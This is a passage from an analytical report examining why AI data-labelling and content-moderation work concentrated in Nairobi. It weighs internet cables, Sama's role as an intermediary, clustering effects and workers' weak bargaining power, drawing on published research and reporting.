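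Roodman also challenged the supporting evidence, in which Hjort and Poulsen used satellite images of lights at night as a sign of rising incomes. The satellite programme switched to a new satellite between 2009 and 2010, and the total light recorded worldwide jumped by more than half. Roodman attributes most of the apparent effect to that switch.

However, Roodman's results don't show that fast internet created no jobs. The standard error on the last two averages is 0.7 points in the comment's introduction and 0.9 in its results section, so an effect of about 2 points remains possible. More fundamentally, with the wider zones, Roodman could not detect that the cables improved internet speeds more near the fibre than farther away. If both areas got faster internet, comparing them reveals little about its effects, because a cable that helped all of Nairobi and its surroundings equally would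 appear to have had no effect.

Hjort and Poulsen don't appear to have published a reply, though Hjort supplied data and comments. Roodman's January 2024 draft mentions Hjort's correction that the original distances took account of fibre lines in neighbouring countries. Roodman revised the comment again in September 2025 and still concluded that the findings were largely not robust. Separately, *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)* (Sangnier, 2023) reproduced most of the original results from Hjort and Poulsen's own files. This supports the calculations but doesn't settle whether 560 metres was a sensible boundary.

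Neither side of this dispute measured data work. The surveys asked people whether they had a job and, in some cases, what kind, but data workers are too few to show up in the answers. The known firms in Nairobi account for about 6,000 people in a city of more than four million, or fewer than two in every thousand residents. The wider-zone estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, about ten times that share. Settling whether Hjort and Poulsen or Roodman is right about employment in Africa would therefore not show whether the cables influence a Californian company's decision to send its pictures to Nairobi.

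### Nairobi's connections, power and offices

By the late 2010s, a connection in Kenya was good enough for most data work. The AEA reported in 2019 that a high-definition film took about an hour to download there, twice as long as in the United States, while in neighbouring Ethiopia it took more than ten hours. If the film was about 5 gigabytes and each picture was 2 megabytes, the Kenyan connection could supply about 40 people each labelling 60 pictures an hour. It could carry only two streams of high-definition video at once, assuming the film lasts two hours, so moderating video takes far more bandwidth than labelling photographs. An office with several hundred moderators needs a much bigger connection than a household, but offices can buy bigger connections.

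Nairobi is also well placed within Kenya's network. On Roodman's map of the region, which combines 3G coverage from 2014 with speed tests from early 2019, broadband is most intensive around a major junction of fibre lines. The map can't show whether the cables or the demand came first, since telecoms companies build where they expect customers and Nairobi was already the capital and the largest city.

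Reliable electricity matters as much as bandwidth, because a firm still pays for its staff and office during a blackout. The seat price includes generators and fuel, so Invest Kenya's 2024 comparison gives a rough idea of whether they still put Kenya at a disadvantage. The seat price minus an agent's pay is about $530–820 a month in Kenya, $540–850 in the Philippines and $470–720 in India. That remainder also covers supervisors, rent, internet and the firm's profit, so low rent could offset a high electricity bill. Even so, Kenya's non-wage costs are similar to those of the Philippines, one of the world's main outsourcing centres, and Kenya no longer has anything like the disadvantage that the $1,700 bandwidth price implied.

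Sama and CloudFactory already have offices in Nairobi, so neither had to wait for the state's 7,500-seat park. An export zone's tax breaks can make Kenya more attractive to an investor, but India and the Philippines have such zones too. A tax break on profits also does little for a company that can't find clients, and finding clients was the main problem for Kenyan-owned firms after 2009.

### Could the work have come without the cables?

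Some of the work could have been done without the cables. Kenyan companies served foreign clients by satellite for years, and labelling text or a modest batch of photographs doesn't need a fast connection, but moderating video on a large scale does. If the 2008 price of $1,700 was for one megabit per second, the usual unit, a moderator watching even low-quality video all day would have used about $1,700 of bandwidth a month. That is five times what a Kenyan call-centre agent earns now. Nairobi could not have become a major site for video moderation at 2008 prices.

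Fast, affordable internet was therefore necessary for much of the work done in Nairobi today, but it was not enough. Rwanda gained access to the same cables and had a government at least as keen on technology, but Mann and colleagues found no active outsourcing sector there. Rwanda is smaller and differs from Kenya in many other ways, so the comparison is loose. The failures in Kenya between 2009 and 2013 are stronger evidence, because the firms had the cables and still lost their foreign clients.

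The government's plans deserve less credit than the cables. TEAMS gave Kenya a second route and probably some competition on price, but SEACOM, which the state did not run, had already opened. The subsidy was small and attracted weak firms, and officials had largely stopped promoting outsourcing abroad by 2013. The marketing may have had a slower effect by making Kenya familiar to foreign companies that later looked for a site. That would be hard to measure, and the managers Mann and Graham interviewed thought the campaign's goodwill had faded by 2012.

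Nor do the cables explain why the work settled in Nairobi in particular. They came ashore at Mombasa, more than 400 kilometres away.

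## The case that early firms and clustering drew the work

While Kenyan-owned outsourcing firms were losing their foreign clients, a San Francisco non-profit called Samasource (now Sama) was sending Silicon Valley's work to Nairobi. That contrast suggests a third explanation, that the work came through a handful of intermediaries who could reach American clients and win their trust. Kenya had the workers and, after 2009, the undersea internet cables, but few Kenyan managers could do the same. Once the intermediaries had trained people and delivered some projects, Nairobi became a safer choice for the next client, and outsourcing firms that came later could hire experienced workers.

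The claim that intermediaries drew the work needs different evidence from the claim that clustering did, because Samasource could have brought in contracts without attracting other firms, and firms could have gathered in Nairobi for reasons unrelated to Samasource.

### Four computers in an internet café

Leila Janah got the idea for Samasource while managing a call centre in Mumbai, where one of her staff commuted from the Dharavi slum. She launched it in September 2008 and chose Kenya as its first location. Janah (2018) recalled in *Reversing Poverty By Giving People Work* that venture capitalists found this ridiculous because Kenya had only satellite internet. She set up a non-profit and asked for donations instead.

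Leila Janah's first partner owned an unprofitable Nairobi internet café with four computers. He was almost certainly Stephen Muthee, the founder of a small data-entry firm called Daproim. The Christian Science Monitor's *Leila Janah helps people in the developing world find work* calls the café owner Steve, and Sateen Sheth, on the website NextBillion, says Muthee started with four computers and a contract to digitise court records. Muthee knew that the big contracts were with companies in places like Los Angeles, but he couldn't get a US visa, according to Daily Maverick's *Samasource, a cyber solution to global poverty*. He told Janah that if she found the contracts, he would find the workers.

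The first customer was Benetech, a Californian non-profit that runs a digital library for people who are blind or dyslexic. Benetech's *Rockstar Nairobi Social Entrepreneur* (2015) says Samasource connected Benetech with Daproim to proofread books. The time difference between California and Kenya helped, because Janah sent the files in the evening and had them back by morning. She also travelled to Kenya and trained the workers in the café herself. Sales reached $30,000 by the end of 2008.

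The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million in three grants, more than the $920,000 the Kenyan government had spent on subsidised bandwidth for the whole industry. S4YE's *Samasource*, a case study from a youth-employment coalition, lists grants of $67,900 in 2009–10, $799,200 in 2010–12 and $750,000 in 2014–15.

With Rockefeller's support, Samasource opened a regional office in Nairobi in 2011. Mikkelsen (2015), in *Poverty Reduction Through Microwork*, a master's thesis that relies heavily on company documents, lists the company's reasons as fast-growing computer literacy and internet access, Kenya's investment in IT and fibre, and the many educated young people who spoke good English. The previous two sections cover these arguments. However, Samasource had already been working in the city for three years when it opened the office, so the list is better evidence of why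 it stayed than of why it first came.

The early worker counts are inconsistent. In the table, the figure of 600 comes from Daily Maverick, the 2016 figure from S4YE, the 2018 figure from Janah and the rest from Mikkelsen.

| Date | Workers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | 600 | Five countries |
| 2010 | about 750 | Kenya only |
| End of 2010 | 254 | Worldwide |
| End of 2011 | 301 | Worldwide |
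| 2012 | 1,049 | Kenya only |
| End of 2012 | 3,454 | Worldwide |
| 2016 | 8,398 | Everyone since 2008 |
| Early 2018 | close to 2,000 | Worldwide, full-time |

Samasource can't have had 750 workers in Kenya if it had only 254 worldwide. Its worldwide count also rose from 301 to 2,133 in the first three months of 2012, which suggests that it switched from counting current workers to counting everyone it had ever given work to. If the Kenyan and worldwide figures for 2012 both include past workers, Kenya accounted for about 30% of the total. Nairobi was important to Samasource, but most of its workers were elsewhere.

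### What the San Francisco office provided

Samasource was a pioneer of impact sourcing. It hired people who earned less than a living wage, typically aged 18 to 30 and with no formal work experience. Donors helped pay for training and expansion, and clients paid for the work. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) cites an Accenture survey in which clients ranked cost and quality above social goals, so the social mission may have helped Janah get meetings but probably didn't win many contracts by itself. Much data labelling comes as short, irregular jobs. The paper notes that impact-sourcing firms would take such jobs, which ordinary outsourcing firms found unattractive.

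Trust was the harder problem, because a client can't inspect labels before workers have made them. A client in California would also struggle to judge a 20-seat firm in Nairobi, or to get its money back if the firm failed.

Samasource took over that risk. Its American staff met the client, agreed the contract and worked out what the job required. Software called SamaHub split the job into small tasks, passed them to partner firms in Kenya and elsewhere, and put the results through up to five layers of checks. Samasource screened the partners beforehand and dropped those that kept missing deadlines. The client therefore had to trust only one nearby supplier.

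Having several partners also made Samasource less likely to miss a deadline. Suppose each partner has a one-in-five chance of missing one. A client with a single Kenyan supplier faces that same risk. If Samasource can spot the problem early and pass the job to a second partner, the deadline is missed only if both partners fail, and the risk falls to one in 25. The benefit would be smaller if both partners were in Nairobi and lost power in the same blackout.

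A Kenyan firm could in theory have opened its own American office, but employing people in Western countries was expensive, as one participant showed in a sketch of his business at a focus group Mann and Graham held in 2013. He also didn't trust the agents who offered to sell for him.

Mann and Graham found that some established Kenyan companies came to depend on Samasource for overseas work and set up sections of disadvantaged workers to qualify for it. This is the best evidence for the intermediary claim. The companies already had trained staff and offices, and they would hardly have reorganised their hiring to reach Samasource's clients if they could have found such clients themselves.

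### From scanned books to Facebook

Samasource started with transcription but had moved on by the time software took over that work. It began its first image-labelling projects for machine learning in 2012, including pictures for Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor, according to a company timeline on the jobs site Great Kenyan Jobs. Janah attributed the shift to working closely with clients' product managers, which lets a supplier learn what they will need next. A newcomer in Accra or Kigali wouldn't have had that contact.

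Samasource also began running its own delivery centres. Mikkelsen points out that relying on partners was risky because they paid the workers, and Samasource's reputation would suffer if one failed to pay. The online magazine This is Africa reported that more than 1,500 young people were training in AI work at Samasource's Nairobi centre, and that the organisation planned to expand the centres it owned. Janah said in January 2018 that it had started to make a profit on its sales in 2017. Samasource became a for-profit company in 2019 and raised $14.8 million from investors, with the original non-profit as its largest shareholder, according to Sama's *Leila Janah*.

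Facebook (now Meta) first hired Sama in 2017, for data labelling. Criddle and Murgia (2023) report in *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* that Sama took on about 1,500 people for this, and that within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating posts. So Facebook already knew a supplier there when it wanted moderators for sub-Saharan Africa. Extending an existing relationship is easier than vetting a new company in a new country, though Facebook may have compared other cities and picked Nairobi on its merits. Facebook's moderation work is probably the clearest case of later work following earlier work.

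### Eleven languages in one office

Facebook announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa in February 2019. It expected to have about 100 reviewers by the end of the year, working in languages including Somali, Oromo, Swahili and Hausa, according to Irish Tech News' *Facebook to Open Its First Content Review Centre in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2019). Kenya has speakers of the first three, but Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger.

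Sama filled gaps in its Nairobi workforce by advertising across Africa for people willing to move. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, answered an advert for Zulu speakers (Perrigo, 2022, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*). A former moderator's report for the Data Workers' Inquiry (2024), a project in which data workers document their own workplaces, lists nine countries that Sama mainly recruited from, including Burundi, Somalia and Namibia. By early 2022 the office had nearly 200 moderators, who together spoke at least 11 African languages.

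That is an average of about 18 people per language, too few to run an office efficiently. If an office has fixed costs of $3,000 a month, the figure invented in the previous section, the cost is $167 per person for 18 people and $15 per person for 200. Sharing one office instead of having one for each language therefore saves about $150 per person a month.

Bringing people to Nairobi costs money too. By Perrigo's figures, a foreign moderator took home roughly $150 a month more than a Kenyan one, mostly because of a relocation bonus. The two amounts nearly cancel out, but the example leaves out other factors. Sama didn't pay the bonus to its Kenyan moderators. Facebook staff also flew in from Dublin every few months to explain new policies, and with separate offices they would have had to visit 11 places instead of one. Facebook wanted round-the-clock cover as well, which is hard to organise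 with small teams spread across the continent.

Other firms did the same. In February 2022 Majorel announced a site in Accra, much closer to most Hausa speakers. In July it was advertising for Hausa- and Yoruba-speaking moderators to work in Nairobi, according to Great Kenyan Jobs' *Career Opportunities at Majorel Kenya* (2022). The Accra site may have been for other clients, or not yet ready. Teleperformance has advertised in Nairobi for speakers of Wolof, a language of Senegal, on the other side of Africa, and its *Content Moderator – Wolof Speaking* states that the job can't be done from home.

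These adverts count against the idea that Nairobi won the work because of its own population's skills. For Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, the firms already had the office and brought in people who spoke the languages. But the adverts only explain why moderation gathered in a single city, not why that city was Nairobi. If Facebook's existing supplier had been in Kampala, the same reasoning would have favoured Kampala.

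### How a cluster would lower costs

Economists have long observed that firms in the same trade tend to settle near one another. In data work, the most obvious reason is the workforce. In the earlier invented example, training a labeller took 80 paid hours and cost $320, so a new firm with 200 labellers would spend $64,000 before it had anything to sell. If half of its recruits had learned the job elsewhere, it would save up to $32,000. Supervisors matter more, because learning to run a team of moderators takes longer than 80 hours. The first firm in a city has to fly supervisors in or wait for its own staff to gain experience, but later firms can hire them from those already there.

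Sama certainly added experienced workers to the labour market. S4YE puts the average stay there at about 12 months, so a centre with 1,000 workers would release roughly 1,000 a year. Of the former workers who had jobs, 51% were in information and communications technology. These figures come from Sama's own monitoring, however, and the 51% may be too high. The same case study puts former workers' average pay at $1,714 a month, which is hard to believe because it is five times what a Kenyan call-centre agent earns.

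Firms can also share suppliers, such as internet providers, recruiters and companies that drive staff home after a night shift. Community groups that train workers are another example. Many in Nairobi's slums had computers but didn't know what employers wanted, so Sama taught their trainers to prepare people for jobs like image tagging and then hired from the groups. Other firms could probably recruit from them too.

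The city's record also matters, because a client that has never bought anything from Kenya will feel safer if another company has done so and been satisfied. Benetech wrote its post about Daproim partly because Carol Wanjiku, who took over the firm after Muthee's death, had asked for a reference. News of a bad record spreads too. One manager told Mann and Graham that a very large client had left Kenya in 2008 and that nothing as big had come since.

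A hypothetical example shows why the order of arrival could matter. Suppose an accepted label costs 7 cents in Nairobi and 6 cents in a rival city with no data-work firms, and each established firm lowers the cost for the next one by 0.3 cents. With three firms in Nairobi, a label there costs 6.1 cents, so a newcomer should still choose the rival. With four, it costs 5.8 cents, so the newcomer should choose Nairobi, which widens the gap for later firms. Nairobi can therefore attract the work despite starting out more expensive, as long as something other than cost, such as a founder's contacts or a foundation's grant, brings in the first four firms.

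Firms that share a workforce also compete for it, which limits how much they can save. This competition may be why Kenyan team leaders cost so much more to employ than Rwandan ones, and so new firms pay heavily for the team leaders' experience.

Nairobi's history limits how much clustering can explain, because the city already had a cluster before Samasource arrived. An industry association formed in 2007 and soon had more than 30 member firms, but the city still lost foreign clients. In 2015 Daproim had 250 part-time staff and more than 7,600 applications from students, but Wanjiku told Benetech that the firm needed more business. Benetech was still its largest customer after seven years of good work, according to *Rockstar Nairobi Social Entrepreneur*.

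Mann and Graham suggest that clients and large outsourcing companies prefer places with a proven record. This worked against Kenya in call centres, where India and the Philippines were far ahead, but newer kinds of work, such as jobs involving social media, were more open. Clustering could therefore have hurt Nairobi in call centres while helping it in newer work.

### Do the later arrivals mention the cluster?

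Digital Divide Data, a Cambodia-based impact-sourcing firm, opened a Kenyan office around the time Samasource was looking for partners there. CloudFactory also uses the impact-sourcing model, according to Muldoon and colleagues. It would be good evidence for clustering if these firms came because Samasource had shown that Nairobi was a workable location, but they also appealed to the same donors. Rockefeller funded Samasource and Daproim and backed the struggling project in Kisumu. A foundation that wants digital jobs in Kenya can produce a group of neighbouring firms even if none of them benefits from the others.

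Knowledge passed between the firms in at least one case, when Daproim's chief executive trained with Digital Divide Data, but he had to go to Cambodia for the training.

The bigger companies that followed talk mostly about languages and talent. Teleperformance calls its Kenyan business a "regional multilingual hub" and lists French, Spanish and German alongside Swahili and English. Akorbi, a Texan language-services company, opened in Nairobi four months after Facebook's announcement. Its press release presented Africa as an emerging market and cited clients who were struggling to serve speakers of African languages (Akorbi 2019). The Serrari Group, a Kenyan financial-information business, comes closest to a clustering argument by crediting Nairobi's "thriving tech ecosystem" for Teleperformance's expansion, but this is an outsider's opinion and names no particular firms.

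Majorel's announcements show that such statements reveal little, because the reasons given could apply to almost any large city. The company chose Accra for its qualified workers, good infrastructure and growing economy, according to Bertelsmann's *Majorel Expands Its Leading Position In Africa* (2022). Two months earlier, it had praised Zagreb for its talent, languages and infrastructure in Multichannel Merchant's *Majorel Enters Croatia and Further Extends Nearshore Capabilities* (2021).

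Companies' silence about neighbouring firms is weak evidence that those firms did not influence their choice of location. A company is unlikely to tell its clients that it picked a city because a competitor had already trained the staff. It may also have other reasons it would rather not advertise, such as government payments. One Kenyan manager told Mann and Graham that governments competing for outsourcing companies often paid the companies about £10,000 per job.

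Counting the firms that arrived can also mislead. Two of the best-known names in Nairobi's data work became one company when Teleperformance bought Majorel in 2023, and a Teleperformance job posting lists Majorel Kenya Limited's offices as the workplace. Majorel also took over Meta's content moderation contract from Sama. The apparent cluster of independent firms may partly reflect a few American clients changing suppliers.

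South Africa's larger outsourcing market is another problem for the clustering explanation. Invest Kenya puts it at $2.9 billion, against $700 million for Kenya's. If firms simply went to the largest cluster in Africa, Facebook's moderators would have been in Cape Town or Johannesburg. The usual reply is that South Africa's cluster specialises in call centres for British and other Western customers, and that a seat there costs about 30% more. That is reasonable, but it makes wages part of the explanation again.

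### Was the first choice an accident?

Janah's meeting with Muthee looks like luck. Three accounts differ on how it happened, but none of the three describes her comparing Nairobi with other cities. Janah said in 2018 that she found the café owner through a network of entrepreneurs, The Christian Science Monitor says she had met him years earlier during fieldwork, and Daily Maverick says they met on a trip while she was still a consultant.

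But Janah had closer ties to other countries. She had taught in Ghana as a teenager and done fieldwork in Mozambique, Senegal and Rwanda as a student. Personal ties alone would have made Accra a more natural place to start. In Nairobi she met Muthee, who already had computers, student workers and some experience of data entry. Meeting him was chance, but the city's history of internet-café outsourcing made her more likely to find someone like him there than in most African capitals.

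By about 2010 Samasource had partners in Uganda, Haiti, India and Pakistan as well as Kenya. It later built a centre in Gulu, in northern Uganda, from shipping containers with solar panels on the roof. The centre had employed more than 400 people by 2018 and was profitable. Janah took this as proof that such a centre could work anywhere with fibre and a long-term loan. She was promoting her model at the time, but if she was right, Nairobi had only small early advantages over other connected towns, and its lead owes more to starting first and having the regional office.

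The comparison can't separate the effect of Nairobi's head start from that of its larger pool of graduates. We also can't infer from Port-au-Prince or Gulu what would have happened if Janah had chosen her first partner in Accra and opened her regional office there.

The companies' own files would provide better evidence. Before opening a new site, a firm normally compares the costs, staff and risks of a shortlist of locations. If Nairobi was already at the top of such lists before 2008, its existing advantages were probably decisive. If it rose only after Samasource's first big contracts, and the documents mention experienced supervisors or satisfied clients, that would support the clustering explanation. Grant agreements would show whether donors had specified Kenya. If personnel records showed that most of the first team leaders at CloudFactory, Majorel and Teleperformance had come from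 Sama, that would confirm the firms drew on a shared workforce. If the firms trained nearly everyone themselves, that workforce did little to attract them.

Outsiders are unlikely to see these files soon because contracts often restrict what outsourcing firms can say, as Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (2025) reports.

Sama made 1,108 workers redundant in 2026 after Meta ended its labelling contract, putting many experienced labellers on the Nairobi job market at once. This offers a way to test, without the companies' cooperation, whether a trained workforce draws firms to the city. If it does, other data-work companies should expand there or move in to hire the former Sama staff. If most of them end up in unrelated jobs or unemployed, the data work probably came to Nairobi because of a few clients' contracts and can leave when those contracts end.

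## The case that workers' weak bargaining power drew the work

Sama made 1,108 people redundant in 2026 because Meta ended a contract that the workers had no part in negotiating. Many labour researchers and workers' groups believe that this imbalance of power brought the work to Nairobi. In their view, clients choose places where neither the workers nor the government can demand much.

According to this argument, clients can move standard tasks between suppliers at little cost, so outsourcing firms have to compete on price, and governments that badly want jobs compete for the firms. Workers bear the burden of this competition because they have few other jobs to turn to and because short contracts, confidentiality agreements and work permits make it risky to complain.

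SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, argues in *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power* that Meta may never have needed to lobby Kenya's government, because its outsourcing firms had already made clear that the work could go elsewhere. Jessica Pidoux told Rest of World that these companies go to countries like Kenya, "where the government is a bit fragile". In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the association's secretary, says technology companies know that Kenya's labour law has gaps and deliberately use them. None of these sources cites a client's explanation for choosing Kenya, so their claims about motive are inferences.

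### How cheaply can a client move the work?

Muldoon and colleagues call much outsourced work "fungible", meaning that one supplier's output can replace another's, and say that small differences in unit cost can move a contract across the world. This is plausible for the whale pictures, because a box drawn in Manila is as useful as one drawn in Nairobi.

The new team still needs training. On the invented figures used earlier, training 200 labellers costs $64,000 and a month of their work costs $128,000 (160 hours each at $4 an hour). A rival that is 10% cheaper saves the client $12,800 a month, so the client recovers the training cost in five months. Switching is worthwhile for a client with two years of pictures left to label, but not for one with three months of work left.

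Moderation should be harder to move, because the new supplier has to find people who speak the right languages and posts keep arriving during the handover. But Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating for Meta in March, Criddle and Murgia reported, leaving about two months for the handover. Preparation may have taken longer than that, because the new contractor, Majorel, had been advertising for Hausa- and Yoruba-speaking moderators in Nairobi since at least July 2022.

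This argument is in tension with the clustering explanation, because Nairobi's trained workforce and good record can do little to keep clients who can leave at almost no cost. Mann and Graham cite earlier research showing that clients value stable relationships and that changing suppliers costs them money. Lower switching costs would strengthen the bargaining-power argument and weaken the case for clustering.

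### How much room do outsourcing firms have?

Clients' power over outsourcing firms quickly affects their workers. A Sama worker told Muldoon and colleagues that anyone who complained of fatigue was warned they would lose their job if the client left. Tubaro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where does AI come from?* that outsourcing lets technology companies set strict standards for data workers without giving them any claim on the profits.

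However, competition on price still leaves the firms some room to improve pay and conditions without losing their contracts. In 2023, after criticism from the research project Fairwork, Sama raised its lowest pay and extended its standard contract to 12 months. Two of its investors were willing to accept lower margins, according to its managers, and some clients had asked for better conditions.

### The locational tournament

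In November 2012 a manager at one of Kenya's largest outsourcing firms told Mann and Graham that governments were competing for foreign companies. The manager reckoned that about 70 countries had put outsourcing in their national plans, which made it a buyers' market. A company could ask each government what it would pay, openly and under the table. If Kenya expected the company to build its own offices and pay its staff more, it could reply, "I'll go to Uganda, I'll go to Botswana."

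The development scholar Lynn Mytelka has called this kind of contest a "locational tournament". Suppose a firm would save $200,000 by choosing Nairobi over Kampala, because it could hire trained staff there. If Uganda offers the firm $500,000, Kenya has to offer more than $300,000 to win. Without Uganda's bid, Kenya wouldn't have needed to offer anything. Kenyan officials can't see the firm's accounts, so they may offer far too much, or respond to a rival bid that doesn't exist. Governments can also offer weaker labour protections, which cost the treasury nothing.

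According to SOMO, President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of the court cases against it, and that Kenya had changed the law in response. The threat was believable because Sama already had a centre there, in Gulu. Ruto's remarks are good evidence that the fear of losing jobs influenced Kenyan policy, whether or not Sama would have left. Meta has denied pushing for the change in the law.

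But Sama had been sending work to Kenya for 16 years by then, so the episode can't explain why the work first came. Kenya also doesn't seem to have offered companies much money in the early years. The manager's figure of £10,000 per job is about four years' pay for a Kenyan call-centre agent at 2024 rates, while the government's bandwidth subsidy came to about $230 for each of the roughly 4,000 people in the industry in 2007. If companies had simply chosen the country that offered the largest payment, Kenya would probably have lost the work.

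### Why workers find it hard to refuse

Sama's managers told Muldoon and colleagues that the company might have around 40,000 job applicants at any given time. It employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa, so there were at least ten applicants for every job. Another 2,000 people had completed its training course, and 1,000 experienced workers were "on the bench", waiting without pay for a new project. Anyone threatening to walk out knew that the company could quickly replace them. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a worker called Andrew says that his employer could fire him at any time and pay the next person "the same peanuts".

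Short contracts make it even easier to get rid of workers who complain, because the firm can let their contracts run out instead of dismissing them. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 15 of 63 respondents had contracts of less than three months, nearly all of them at Sama.

Nairobi had several employers, but workers' accounts suggest that this did not always improve their position by letting them leave a bad firm for a better one. A worker interviewed in BehanBox's *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026) finished a night shift at Sama and started at CloudFactory the same morning, but found monthly contracts and no medical cover there. In Tech Policy Press' *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies from Exploiting African Labor?*, a former Sama moderator writes that Majorel rejected all the dismissed moderators who applied to it. The moderator concluded that the firms had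 blacklisted them for organising. That would explain the rejections, but the account offers no direct proof of a blacklist.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement can have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting an unreleased product or the privacy of people whose posts a moderator reads. But a broad one may also stop workers from naming a client on a CV or comparing pay with people who do the same client's work at another firm. AlgorithmWatch found that some workers also face non-compete clauses, which restrict them from working for a rival.

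These agreements also limit workers' ability to name and shame companies, which Joan Kinyua, the Data Labelers Association's president, considers the most effective tactic. She told the AI Now Institute that it has worked where laws have not, because technology companies dislike bad publicity. A worker who has signed a strict agreement may risk a lawsuit by naming the company. According to Koebler, the association is campaigning against such agreements.

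Fear may keep people quiet even without an agreement. In the Pidoux survey, 52 of 63 respondents reported fearing reprisal for speaking up. Most respondents had already left their jobs, so the share among current employees could be quite different.

### Work permits

Foreign moderators have another reason to stay quiet, because they need a permit to work in Kenya. The permit costs 500,000 shillings, according to an openDemocracy investigation republished by ZAM Magazine, and employers usually pay for it. Moderators at Teleperformance typically earn about 50,000 shillings a month, so buying their own permit would take about ten months' pay.

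Ten current and former Teleperformance moderators told openDemocracy that they had worked in Nairobi illegally despite repeatedly asking for permits. One of their colleagues, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, asked to go home to Nigeria for Christmas in 2024. Her brother says a manager told her she could be arrested if she tried to leave Kenya. Teleperformance denies that anyone works without a permit and says every application is either approved or in progress. OpenDemocracy also examined passports and found a pattern of people entering on two-month visitor visas and staying on, which makes the workers' account more convincing than testimony alone would.

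Even these workers had some power when they acted together. In November 2023, days after police arrested two Nigerian colleagues over their papers, Olubunmi helped lead a protest outside the office. The protesters went home when a senior manager promised them permits, but a year later Olubunmi still didn't have a valid one.

The permit problem arose because firms chose to handle many African languages from one office, which meant hiring from abroad. It can't explain why they chose Nairobi, because foreign staff would have needed work permits in most other countries too. It might give firms a reason to keep the work there, if migrants who can't easily leave are also less likely to quit.

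### The moderators' union and the Data Labelers Association

Daniel Motaung tried to organise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019, and the company fired him. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 current and former moderators for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to register the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. They wanted to bargain for better conditions, including proper mental health care, and opened the union to moderators for any major technology company. Two non-profits, Foxglove and Germany's Superrr Lab, paid for the meeting.

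The union was still not formally registered in 2026. Pidoux and colleagues, who include several of its leaders, blame difficulties with the local government and say the lack of registration also blocks independent funding.

Data labellers had similar trouble. According to WageIndicator, ten of them formed a group in late 2023 and wanted to start a trade union, but found this difficult and set up an association instead. Kinyua writes in *Organizing Across Borders* that a 2024 workshop in Nairobi persuaded them to organise formally. There they met content moderators from Essen, Germany, who had won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain.

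The Data Labelers Association launched on 13 February 2025 and gained 339 members in its first week. It offers members legal help and mental health support, and seeks collective agreements with the intermediary companies between labellers and technology firms. Kinyua has also helped write a model contract and a voluntary code of conduct. Ephantus Kanyugi, another founder, says CloudFactory is willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. If it does, that will be further evidence that outsourcing firms can afford some concessions.

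### Digital colonialism and digital apartheid

Some critics see Nairobi's data work as part of a longer colonial history. At a Data Labelers Association event in 2026, a speaker compared Meta and Apple to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which ran much of what is now Kenya before the British government took over.

"Digital colonialism" is the academic version of this comparison. Muldoon and colleagues quote Renata Avila, who defines it as "the deployment of imperial power over a vast number of people" through rules, designs, languages and cultures that serve dominant countries. They also cite the theorist Michael Kwet, who emphasises the ownership of software, hardware and networks. Applied to data work, the claim is that poorer countries supply cheap labour, much as colonies once supplied raw materials, while American companies own the resulting systems and keep most of the profit.

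Pidoux and colleagues argue that African moderators absorb the psychological harm of cleaning up the internet, mainly for Western users, while platforms do little to protect Africans from hate speech and incitement. They call this unequal protection "digital apartheid", a phrase they trace to the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who used it in 2021. This only partly describes Facebook's Nairobi office, whose moderators concentrated on posts from the region and so were protecting other Africans. The critics can still say that Facebook employed far too few moderators there.

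Neither idea explains much about the choice of city. If Facebook had put its moderators in Accra, the same American company would have owned the platform and kept the profits. Colonial history helps narrow the list of countries, because language ties influence where clients send work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told WageIndicator that French companies outsource to French-speaking African countries, while India does data work for English-speaking ones. Language may help explain why American clients chose Kenya over Madagascar, but Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda were British colonies too.

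### Does weak bargaining power single out Nairobi?

Outsourcing firms reply that they provide formal jobs where few exist. One senior Sama manager put its wages at 10–15% above the local rate for outsourcing, and many workers told Muldoon and colleagues that the job had been a lifeline. This is a serious defence of the jobs, but it doesn't contradict the critics' account of why clients came, since both sides agree that Kenyans have few good alternatives.

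The wage explanation also relies on workers' lack of alternatives, so the two explanations are easy to confuse, but their predictions differ. If clients care only about cost, a union or a lawsuit should matter to them only when it makes the work more expensive. If they want workers who can't make demands, they should prefer a city with weaker unions and courts even when another city costs the same.

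Weak bargaining power is also common outside Nairobi. Launch Base Africa's *The Delete Button* (2026) describes moderators in Lagos and Cape Town as equally disposable. Gulu is even stronger evidence against the theory. Sama is one of the largest formal employers in the town of about 200,000 people, so workers who fall out with the company have very few other employers to turn to. Yet Sama kept most of its East African workforce in Nairobi, where workers had more employers to choose from and better access to lawyers and journalists.

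Kenya's courts are another difficulty for this argument, since they have allowed moderators to sue Meta there. Kenya would have been a poor choice for a client seeking the most compliant country in Africa, although the client may not have foreseen the lawsuits. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators, thinks Meta has since sent governments the message that "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". Reporters later found Meta's moderation work in Ghana. But Meta planned to keep about 1,500 Sama labellers when the moderation work ended in 2023, and its labelling contract lasted until 2026. A company determined to leave any country where workers sued would probably have moved both kinds of work.

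The argument is therefore stronger on how clients and firms can treat workers than on why they chose Nairobi. Large, standard labelling jobs are cheap to move, governments do compete for employers, and many workers can't safely complain. The claim that price competition forces firms to offer poor terms is weaker, given the improvements at Sama. The claim that clients picked Nairobi because its workers had little bargaining power has the least support.

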